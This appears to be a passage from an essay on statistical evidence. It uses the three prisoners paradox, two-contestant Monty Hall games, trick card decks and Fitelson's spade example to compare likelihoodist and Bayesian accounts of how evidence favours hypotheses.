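Pawitan resolves the paradox by treating the two answers as a single observation. Suppose the guard tosses an independent coin for each question. If A goes free, the coin decides what the guard tells A, but he has to tell B "C". If B goes free, he has to tell A "C", and the coin decides what he tells B. If C goes free, he has no choice in either answer. At most one answer depends on a coin in each case, so the independence of the coins makes no difference.

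| Who goes free | A hears "B", B hears "A" | A hears "B", B hears "C" | A hears "C", B hears "A" | Both hear "C" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both men hear "C", the likelihoods for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The two answers together favour neither A nor B, so an exchange helps neither man. Multiplying the separate ratios gives the same result, because what A heard favours B by 2 to 1 and what B heard favours A by 2 to 1.

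We can see where the separate ratios come from by imagining 600 such cases, with each man going free in 200. A hears "C" in 300 cases, and B goes free in 200 of them. B also hears "C" in 300 cases, and A goes free in 200 of those. These two sets of 300 overlap only in the 200 cases where both men hear "C", and A and B each go free in 100 of those.

Pawitan says that A's reasoning is incomplete if he doesn't know what B heard. That is fair, but A has not made a mistake. If he secretly swapped the cell numbers on the governor's order every time he heard "C", he would go free in 200 of the 300 cases instead of 100. The conflict arises because A and B each have a different part of the data. Pawitan adds that an outsider who knew both answers, such as the guard, would see no advantage in swapping. The guard is an odd example, since he also knows who will go free. A cleaner who overheard both conversations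 would be a better one.

The result also depends on the coins being fair. Suppose the guard always says "C" to A when he can, but still tosses a coin for B. If both men hear "C", the likelihood is 1 for A and 1/2 for B, so the pair of answers favours A by 2 to 1. B would gain from an exchange and A would lose. Grünwald and Halpern consider a jailer who says "C" only when he has to, so if A hears it, he can be certain that B will go free. A jailer who treated both men this way could never say "C" to both. Whatever the guard's habits, someone who knows both answers has a single likelihood ratio between A and B, which can't favour both men.

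### What a willing partner gives away

Suppose the two men cannot compare answers, but each knows that the other has asked. Both must consent to an exchange. Pawitan argues that if both are willing, the exchange must be neutral.

A has heard "C", and B has heard either "A" or "C". If B heard "A", then A will die and B will live. An exchange would save A, but B knows this and will refuse. If B heard "C", he may be willing, but then the exchange is neutral. A would therefore gain only in a case where B refuses, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

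In the 600 cases, A hears "C" 300 times. In 100 of these, B has heard "A" and always goes free. In the other 200, B has heard "C", and A and B each go free half the time. A would gain from an exchange with B only because of the first 100 cases, and those never lead to an exchange.

B's consent is thus further evidence that A will go free. B was certain to hear "C" and consent if A goes free, but had only an even chance of hearing it if B himself goes free. His consent favours A by 2 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the guard's answer to A.

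This works only if B would have refused after hearing "A". If B would have agreed out of friendship whatever he heard, his consent gives A no information, the ratio stays at 2 in favour of B, and A gains by the exchange.

It also works if B never asked the guard anything but knows that A did. A would not want to exchange with a man he knew would die, so his proposal shows that he heard "C". That favours B by 2 to 1, and B should refuse. The words "C will die" therefore favour whichever of A and B did not ask the guard, even if B hears them in both cases.

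### News instead of an answer

In the other version of the puzzle, A hears of C's death on the news instead of from the guard.

Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006), in *Unpredictability, probability updating and the three prisoners paradox*, attribute the difference to whether A expected the information. If he planned from the start to ask, his chance stays at 1/3, provided he thinks the warden has no preference between the two names. They say A is right to raise it to 1/2 if the warden tells him unexpectedly. If the warden may be lying, and A ends up believing the unexpected remark with probability *p*, they give his chance as *p*/2.

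A's chance of going free seems to depend on how the guard chooses a name, not on whether the news surprises A. A guard who starts gossiping unasked, but still would not tell a man of his own death, has the same choice of names as before. If he tosses a coin when he has two, he says "C" to A with probability 1/2 if A goes free and 1 if B does, however surprised A is. A's chance rises to 1/2 only if the guard was as likely to say "C" in both cases, which is the condition under which naive conditioning works. This would be true, for example, if the guard picked one of the two doomed men at random and would have told A if he had picked him.

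In Pawitan's model, the two executions take place in random order, and the data are the name of the first man to die. In one variation, A has been promised that if he is to die, he will not be first. In another, A and B have each been promised this, and each knows about the other's promise. The table gives the probabilities for the original model and both variations.

| Promises | Who goes free | A dies first | B dies first | C dies first | Sum |
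|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| None | B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| None | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| To A | A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| To A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To A | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| To A and B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To A and B | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To A and B | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without promises, the news that C died first has likelihoods of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so an exchange neither helps nor hurts A. The "A dies first" column has to stay, even though A could not have heard the news if he had died first, because his survival is itself evidence that favours A over B. The forgetful host's cancelled games have to stay for the same reason.

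With a promise to A alone, the likelihoods are 1/2, 1 and 0. The second is 1 because if B is to go free, A and C die, and the promise means that C must go first. A should therefore ask to exchange, and B should refuse if he knows about the promise. If B doesn't know, he will use the first part of the table and think the exchange neutral. He may then agree to it, which would raise A's chance of going free and lower his own. So mutual consent does not make an exchange neutral unless each man knows what kind of information the other has.

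A also has to know whether the prison arranged the order of executions to keep its promise, as the table assumes. Suppose instead that the prison drew the order at random, and an official looked at the list and told A truthfully whether he was first. A again learns that he is not first, possibly in the same words, and then that C has died. But if B is to go free, C was first on the list only half the time, so the likelihoods are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and A has no reason to exchange.

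When the prison has made promises to both A and B, C's death has likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0, and an exchange is neutral again. But the last row of the table (a column in Pawitan's layout) adds up to 0, so it is not a probability distribution. If C goes free, A and B both die, and one of them has to be first, so the prison cannot keep both promises. Pawitan prints totals under his other two news tables but not under this one.

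One repair is to allow the prison to break its promise. Then, if C goes free, either A or B dies first, with probability 1/2 each, say, so the row adds up to 1. This doesn't affect the comparison between A and B after C's death, because C's death rules out C going free.

The other repair is to suppose that the prison makes only promises it can keep. A and B can then already infer from the two promises that C will die, so the news adds nothing. The promises are themselves data and need their own likelihoods. If an official who knows the outcome makes both promises whenever he can keep them, they favour neither A nor B. But suppose he would have promised A in any case, and is readier to promise B when the promise requires nothing of him. He always promises B if B is to go free, does so half the time if A is, and never does if C is. The promise to B then favours B over A by 2 to 1, even before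 anyone has died.

### Two contestants and one car

The prisoners' situation can be restated with doors. Suppose two contestants play for the same car in separate studios. The first picks Door 1 and the second picks Door 2. The informed host visits each studio and follows the standard rules, tossing a coin when he has a choice, and both contestants see him open Door 3. The first contestant's evidence favors Door 2 over Door 1 by 2 to 1, and the second's favors Door 1 by the same ratio. A viewer who watches both broadcasts has no reason to prefer either door.

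The usual ratio of 2 therefore applies to someone who knows only that the contestant picked Door 1 and the host then opened Door 3. A contestant who learns about the other studio has more data and needs a new likelihood.

In Baumann's two-player game, each player also favours the other's door and knows only one of the two picks. Baumann argues that this difference in knowledge is irrelevant, because the players could forget their picks and still tell the host to switch.

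Sprenger explains that the point about forgetting does not help, because a player who has forgotten the number of the first pick can still ask to switch but cannot say how probable it is that the car is behind Door 2. Both players have the same confidence in "the other door", which is Door 2 for one of them and Door 1 for the other. Similarly, A and B would each say that the other man is twice as likely to go free. A prisoner who forgot which of the two he was could still ask for an exchange, but he could not say whether the guard's answer favoured A or B.

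Baumann is right that people who share all the relevant information should agree, and the prisoners do agree about B's chances once they compare answers. Until then, they disagree because each knows only his own answer.

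## Whether a likelihood ratio can justify switching

If a contestant picks Door 1 and the coin-tossing host opens Door 3, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of Door 2 over Door 1. The contestant, who knows nothing else relevant, must then decide whether to switch, and it isn't obvious that the ratio alone is enough to decide.

### Evidence, belief and action

Richard Royall's *Statistical Evidence* (1997) separates three questions about an observation: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence about one hypothesis against another. Mayo (2018) explains in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* that he answers each by a different method. He uses Bayesian posterior probabilities for belief. For action, he looks at how well a rule performs over many uses, sometimes taking losses into account. He uses the law of likelihood only for evidence.

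*Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) illustrates the three questions with a medical test. Eve tests positive for a skin disease. The probability of a positive result is 95 per cent if she has the disease and 5 per cent if she does not, so the result favours the disease by 19 to 1. But if only one person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that Eve has it is still about 0.2 per cent. What the doctor should do also depends on the treatment. If it is harmless, the doctor can reasonably prescribe it without knowing how common the disease is, but if it could harm a healthy person, the doctor should first be nearly certain that Eve has the disease.

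In Royall's view, a low prior can outweigh the evidence but can't reverse its direction. In a 2004 article that Mayo quotes in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, he called it "simply and unequivocally wrong" to conclude from the 0.2 per cent that the test is evidence that Eve is healthy.

The host's ratio of 2 measures only the strength of the evidence. Royall based his benchmarks of 8 and 32 for such ratios on an urn in which either all the balls are white or half of them are. Each white ball drawn and put back doubles the ratio in favour of "all white", so one draw is as strong as the evidence from the open door, three in a row give 8, and five give 32. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, reports the criticism that the benchmarks seem arbitrary and that there is no reason to treat the urn as a model for all evidence.

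Royall's other two methods do not help Pawitan's contestant, who knows nothing about where the car is and picked Door 1 without rolling a die. The contestant has no prior from which to calculate a posterior probability, and switching has no guaranteed success rate because the contestant did not pick the door at random.

### What the size of the prize can do

Pawitan's appeal to how much better a car is than a goat can't favour either door, because the contestant is playing for the same car with both. A formula makes this precise. Let *V* be the difference in value between the car and a goat, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the probabilities of Doors 1 and 2 after the host has opened Door 3. The expected gain from switching is

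*V* × (*P*₂ − *P*₁)

Because *V* is positive, it affects the size of the gain or loss from switching but not its sign. If the car is probably behind Door 1, raising its value gives the contestant more reason to stay.

If switching cost money, say $1,000, the size of the prize would matter. If the car is worth $30,000 more than a goat, switching is worthwhile when *P*₂ exceeds *P*₁ by more than 1/30. If the car is worth only $2,000 more, the difference must exceed 1/2. In the standard game the difference is 1/3, so the contestant should pay to switch for the expensive car but not for the cheap one. Both calculations require the probabilities, which Pawitan does not assign.

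Eve's doctor has to consider how much harm each mistake would do, because treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one are not equally harmful. The contestant loses the car with either mistake, and so only needs to know which of the two doors has the higher probability of hiding it, not how high that probability is.

An example from Hacking's 1972 review, which Mayo quotes, makes it look unwise for the contestant to skip probabilities and simply act on the maximum likelihood estimate. An army captures one enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176. The numbers start at 1. If the enemy made *N* tanks, the probability of capturing this one is 1/*N*, provided that *N* is at least 2176. The likelihood is therefore highest when *N* is 2176, the smallest number possible. An army that prepares for exactly that many tanks can't have too many defences, but it might have too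 few.

Hacking suggests the defence that the law only ranks 2,176 above each larger number and is not a rule for choosing an estimate. But a contestant who accepts this defence can't switch merely because Door 2 has the highest likelihood. The captured tank also favours a total of 2,176 over 4,352 by 2 to 1, the same ratio as the open door gives for Door 2. Hacking doubts that equal ratios mean equal support in such different problems.

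### Gandenberger's argument

The philosopher Greg Gandenberger argues that no rule based on likelihoods alone can get us from evidence to belief or action. He accepts the likelihood principle and has published a new proof of it. His target is *methodological likelihoodism*, the view that likelihood functions alone can provide an adequate, self-contained methodology for science. Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, argues as follows:

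1. An adequate, self-contained methodology must provide good norms of commitment, which are rules about which hypotheses to accept or rely on.
2. A good norm of this kind must satisfy certain minimal requirements.
3. No norm based purely on likelihoods satisfies those requirements.
4. Methodological likelihoodism is therefore false.

The third premise is a mathematical result, so a likelihoodist who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject one of the first two. The obvious choice is the first, since perhaps a likelihoodist can report what the evidence favours and leave the rest to others. That is reasonable for a statistician writing up a trial, but the contestant has to choose, because saying nothing means keeping Door 1.

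Gandenberger (2015), in *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications*, describes a conflict between three things we might want a statistical method to do: respect what the data mean as evidence, directly guide belief or action, and use no inputs that lack a basis in evidence. He argues that frequentist methods do not respect the evidence, likelihoodist methods do not directly guide belief or action, and Bayesian methods use priors that may have no basis in evidence. He still recommends using Bayesian methods more widely.

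One simple norm would be that anyone whose total evidence favours A over B by at least *r* to 1, for some fixed *r* greater than 1, should believe A over B. Tokhadze gives a counterexample similar to Gandenberger's own. A machine holds ten numbered tickets and may select any number of them, including none. On one hypothesis, it selects each ticket with probability 1/2. On each of the others, it always selects one particular set. In its first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. This result has probability 1/1,024 if the selection is random and 1 if the machine always selects that set, so it favours that fixed set by 1,024 to 1. But any other result would have favoured some other fixed set just as strongly, and it would be absurd to believe after a single run that the machine is not random. Setting *r* at 2,000 does not help, because with an eleventh ticket the ratio would be 2,048.

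The doors also provide a counterexample to the claim that a high enough likelihood ratio justifies switching. Suppose there are nine doors, and the producers hide the car behind Door 1 in 90 per cent of games and spread the rest evenly over the other eight. The contestant picks Door 1, and the informed host opens all but one of the other doors. If the car is behind Door 1, he is equally likely to leave any of the other eight closed. The likelihood ratio is 8 in favour of the other closed door, but the first pick is still right in 90 per cent of games. With a million doors the ratio is 999,999, and switching still wins only 10 per cent of games. Adding doors can therefore raise the ratio above any threshold in a game where the contestant should stay.

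A likelihoodist could reply that a contestant who knows the producers' habits has prior probabilities and should use them. But the fixed threshold is meant for contestants who do not know those habits, and such a contestant may be on this show without realising it.

### Comparative belief without a full prior

Tokhadze replies that likelihoodists never had to accept a single threshold for every problem. They need only say that for each pair of hypotheses, some ratio would be large enough. With the ticket machine, the threshold could be anywhere between 1,024 and 2²⁰ (about a million), so the first run would not be enough to prefer the fixed set to random selection. A second run that selected different tickets would refute that fixed set, while one that selected the same tickets would raise the ratio to 2²⁰, which passes the threshold.

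Tokhadze sets the threshold using the odds form of Bayes's theorem, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Hypothesis A is more probable than B after the evidence if the likelihood ratio of A to B is greater than the prior probability of B divided by that of A. This requires only a ratio of priors, and a rough estimate is often enough. Scientists may judge two theories to be about equally plausible from their simplicity, scope and past predictions, without knowing how probable either is or what other theories might be true.

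Tokhadze's example comes from brain scans of people considering the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it for the same result. One explanation is that pushing causes a stronger emotional response. Another is that people apply a single moral rule that permits diverting but not pushing. Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing, which fits the first explanation better. Tokhadze thinks we can now call the emotional explanation the more probable of the two, even though a third might predict the scans better than either.

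He admits that some ratios of priors are too controversial for this method. Suppose life is equally probable whether God designed the constants of physics or there are very many universes with different constants. Which explanation is more probable then depends on which seemed more plausible beforehand, and people disagree about that.

With a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, Door 2 is now more probable than Door 1 unless Door 1 was at least twice as probable to begin with. The contestant can ignore Door 3's prior. Priors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for Doors 1, 2 and 3 lead to odds of 4 to 3 in favour of Door 2 over Door 1, and so do priors of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.75. Even if *q*, the host's preference for Door 3, is unknown, Door 2 is still at least as probable as Door 1 if it was so beforehand. This comparison is much like the one in Fallis and Lewis's Favoring Procedure. Since switching wrongly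 and staying wrongly both lose the car, believing that Door 2 is at least as probable as Door 1 is enough to justify switching.

This belief depends on a ratio of priors as well as on likelihoods. *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* denies that there is any good way to use likelihoods to guide belief or action without appealing to prior probabilities. Tokhadze acknowledges that his principle about thresholds gives no guidance by itself. But he shows that adding much less than a complete prior to the likelihoods is enough, and this result is more useful to the contestant.

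The contestant also needs grounds for the comparison. Doors do not differ in simplicity or scope, as theories do, and Pawitan's contestant knows nothing about the show's past. That leaves only the principle of indifference. Tokhadze explains that likelihoodists distrust this principle because scientists rarely know all the possible hypotheses, and because the probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Neither problem affects the choice between Doors 1 and 2. There are only three doors, and even if we counted Door 3 as two half-doors, the principle would still give Doors 1 and 2 equal probabilities.

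A strict likelihoodist could still object, correctly, that ignorance is not evidence that the doors were equally probable. But without some comparison of this kind, the contestant has no argument for switching. I would accept the comparison because it requires only that Door 1 was less than twice as probable as Door 2, and nothing the contestant knows suggests otherwise.

### Fifty-two aces of diamonds

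Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, and the top card is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds. By the law of likelihood, the card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, well above Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. Royall discusses this example and admits that the conclusion seems unfair, since any card would favour a matching trick deck over the normal one.

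Royall nevertheless accepts the result. He thinks people who find it disturbing are confusing evidence with belief. If you still think the deck is normal, that is because the evidence for the trick deck, though strong, was not strong enough to overcome your low prior probability for it. He adds that the card is evidence for this trick deck over a normal one, not evidence against the normal deck without a comparison.

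Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, thinks this answer misses the problem. If the deck is normal, the law will favour some trick deck over it with probability 1. A method that is certain to favour a false hypothesis has not tested anything, and Mayo denies that its result is good evidence. She also argues that priors can't solve the problem. A plausible hypothesis may have the same prior whether the investigator stated it in advance or made it up to fit the data, but the data are a better test of it in the first case. She adds that an investigator who has to correct the evidence by personal belief is likely to go easy on a favourite theory.

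A bet shows the difference that Mayo describes. Chugg and colleagues show that if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio of a rival stated in advance averages 1. Suppose you name the ace of diamonds and bet a dollar on it at fair odds. With a normal deck, you get back $52 once in 52 draws and nothing otherwise, an average of $1. Someone who could name the card after seeing it would get back $52 every time. When the ace of diamonds comes up, the likelihood ratio is 52 for both people, so we can't tell from it which of them had to risk anything.

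Michael Lew, commenting on Mayo's post, objects that the law applies only to hypotheses within the same statistical model. He argues that the hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did belongs to a different model, with a different number of parameters. This restriction may exclude some made-up hypotheses, but it doesn't exclude the trick deck. A single parameter with 53 possible values can cover the normal deck and the 52 trick decks, and each value gives every card a definite probability.

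Another answer to the objection is to ask whether the deck is a trick deck of any kind. If all 52 trick decks are equally probable, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds from "some trick deck" is 1/52, the same as from a normal deck. The card is therefore no evidence of a trick, and only shows which trick deck it must be if it is one. This result seems right, but it requires using weights for the trick decks, which Royall tries to avoid doing.

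A Monty Hall game with 53 doors has the same likelihoods as the deck. The contestant picks Door 1, and the informed host opens all but one of the other 52 doors. If the car is behind Door 1, each of those 52 doors is equally likely to be the one left closed.

| | Cards | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hypothesis | The deck is normal | The car is behind Door 1 |
| Its rivals | 52 trick decks | 52 other doors |
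| Observation | The ace of diamonds comes up | The host leaves Door 2 closed |
| Likelihood of the starting hypothesis | 1/52 | 1/52 |
| Likelihood of the matching rival | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 52 | 52 |
| Prior probability of the starting hypothesis | 0.999, say | 1/53 |
| Posterior probability, if the rivals began equal | 0.999 | 1/53 |

The contestant should switch, but the person with the cards should keep thinking the deck is normal. The likelihoods are the same in both columns, so they can't explain this difference, but the priors do, as Royall says.

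How often the method misleads does not by itself separate the two cases either, because the doors are just as certain to mislead when the first pick is right. Mayo could accept this and still advise switching. In reply to a comment from Gandenberger, she writes that she may believe or even know a claim while rejecting a test as "horrible evidence" for it. Gandenberger keeps the law as an account of evidence and takes such cases to show that likelihoods alone do not provide good rules of commitment.

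### Fitelson's spade

The philosopher Branden Fitelson argues in a 2007 paper that the law is wrong even about evidence. Someone draws a card at random from a normal deck, and you learn that it is a spade. One hypothesis is that the card is the ace of spades, and another is that it is black. The probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if it is black, so by the law the evidence favours the ace by 2 to 1. But a spade is certain to be black and has only a 1 in 13 chance of being the ace. It seems absurd for evidence to favour a doubtful hypothesis over one that it proves.

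Fitelson considers a *weak law of likelihood* that avoids this result. It adds a condition about what happens if each hypothesis is false. On this law, E favours H₁ over H₂ if

- E is more probable when H₁ is true than when H₂ is true, and
- E is no more probable when H₁ is false than when H₂ is false.

The probability of a spade is 12/51 if the card is not the ace of spades and 0 if it is not black. The second condition therefore fails, and the weak law does not apply.

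To get a result in such cases, one can measure how strongly evidence confirms each hypothesis by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, P(E | H)/P(E | not-H). This ratio is 4.25 for the ace of spades (1 divided by 12/51). For black it is 1/2 divided by 0, which we can treat as infinite, so on this measure the spade favours black over the ace of spades.

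Fitelson uses the Monty Hall problem to rank theories of favouring by how much they depend on the priors. Under the law of likelihood, the host's opening of Door 3 favours Door 2 over Door 1 whatever the priors, as Bradley and Fitelson's argument also implies. The measure P(E | H)/P(E | not-H) can give the opposite result. For example, it favours Door 1 over Door 2 when the priors for Doors 1, 2 and 3 are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.5, and *q* is 1/2.

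| | Door 1 | Door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Probability that Door 3 opens if the car is there | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability that Door 3 opens if the car is elsewhere | 0.02/0.52 ≈ 0.038 | 0.24/0.98 ≈ 0.245 |
| P(E given H)/P(E given not-H) | 13 | about 4.1 |
| Posterior probability | about 0.92 | about 0.08 |

If the car is not behind Door 1, it is almost certainly behind Door 3, and then the host would have opened Door 2. The host is therefore very unlikely to open Door 3 unless the car is behind Door 1. This measure favours Door 1, although the likelihood ratio favours Door 2 by 2 to 1. The weak law does not apply, because the host is more likely to open Door 3 when the car is not behind Door 2 (0.245) than when it is not behind Door 1 (0.038). With equal priors, these probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2, so both conditions hold and the weak law favours Door 2.

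We can test how much each theory depends on the priors by keeping Door 1's prior at 0.48 and finding how high Door 2's prior must be for the open door to favour Door 2. The next table also includes a measure that subtracts the old probability from the new one. The last row compares the posteriors, which is a theory of what to believe rather than of what the evidence favours.

| Quantity to compare between the doors | Door 2's prior must be above |
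|---|---|
| P(E given H), the law of likelihood | 0 |
| P(E given H)/P(E given not-H) | 0.067 |
| P(H given E) − P(H) | 0.110 |
| P(H given E) | 0.24 |

Changing Door 1's prior changes the figures but not the order. If the coin-tossing host's action favours Door 2 on one row of the table, it also favours Door 2 on every row above it. Likelihoodists see the law's independence from priors as its main advantage, but in Fitelson's example that independence produces the wrong answer.

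### Sober's restriction and a better one

In a 2008 passage that Tokhadze quotes, Elliott Sober advises people to be Bayesians when they can defend their priors empirically, and otherwise to "change the subject" from belief to evidence. If we likewise apply the law of likelihood only when we lack defensible priors, the spade is no longer a counterexample, because anyone can work out the prior probabilities for a shuffled deck. The law would still apply to Pawitan's contestant, who has no usable priors.

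Fitelson sees a dilemma here. If the law applies to every case, the spade example refutes it. If it applies only where there are no usable priors, likelihoodists have to explain why a missing prior should make it true. Under the restricted law, when the host opens Door 3, his action favours Door 2 for a contestant who has no priors. Suppose the producers then reveal that they hide the car behind Doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.5. On the measure P(E | H)/P(E | not-H), the same action then favours Door 1. The host and his rule have not changed, so it would be strange if what his action favours depended on whether the contestant had heard from the producers.

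The best reply for a likelihoodist is to restrict the hypotheses instead. Royall applies the law to simple hypotheses, and Tokhadze states it for competing ones. "Black" is neither simple nor a competitor of "ace of spades", since the ace of spades is one of the 26 black cards. Changing it to "black but not the ace of spades" makes it a competitor. Of the 25 cards this covers, 12 are spades, so the probability of a spade is 12/25 and the likelihood ratio is about 2.1 in favour of the ace. This result no longer seems absurd, because learning that the card is a spade does not prove the revised hypothesis and lowers the odds against the ace from 25:1 to 12:1.

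The case with priors of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.5 is almost the same problem. Door 2 corresponds to the ace of spades, Door 1 to the other 25 black cards and Door 3 to the 26 red ones. The open door corresponds to learning that the card is a spade. The only difference is that *q* is 1/2 instead of 12/25. Here too, the odds favoring Door 1 over Door 2 fall by half, from 24:1 to 12:1.

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, give this reply a mathematical basis. They consider two hypotheses that cannot both be true, and the probability of one of them assuming that one of the two is true. For simple hypotheses that both allow the evidence, they show that the law favours H₁ over H₂ exactly when the evidence raises this probability of H₁ whatever prior a Bayesian starts with. In the example, the probability that the car is behind Door 2, assuming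 that it is behind Door 1 or Door 2, rises from 4 per cent to about 8 per cent. The size of the rise depends on the prior, but the probability always rises if both doors had some chance to begin with.

On this view the law does not need Sober's restriction. The contestant's evidence favours Door 2 over Door 1 both before and after the producers reveal the priors. The figures of 13 and 4.1 measure how well each door does against all the other possibilities together, which is a separate question. Most of Door 1's gain comes from ruling out Door 3, which does not help in choosing between Doors 1 and 2. Chandler (2013), in *Contrastive Confirmation*, also prefers the law of likelihood after comparing it with three other probabilistic accounts of how evidence supports one hypothesis over another.

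The reply may make likelihoodists less independent of Bayesians, because it defends the law as a statement of what all Bayesians agree about. It also gives better support for the direction of the evidence than for using the likelihood ratio, 2, to measure its strength. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf extend their result to people who cannot give exact probabilities but can judge, for instance, that the host is more likely to open Door 3 if the car is behind Door 2 than if it is behind Door 1. These people can still say that the open door favours Door 2. But Mayo-Wilson and Saraf find no plausible equivalent of the claim that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours it, and they suggest this claim may seem right only because statisticians usually work with exact numbers.

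Bayesians with different priors will agree that the host's action has moved the odds towards Door 2, but they may disagree about whether to switch. A contestant whose priors for Doors 1, 2 and 3 are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.5 should stay, since the car is still 12 times as probable behind Door 1 as behind Door 2.
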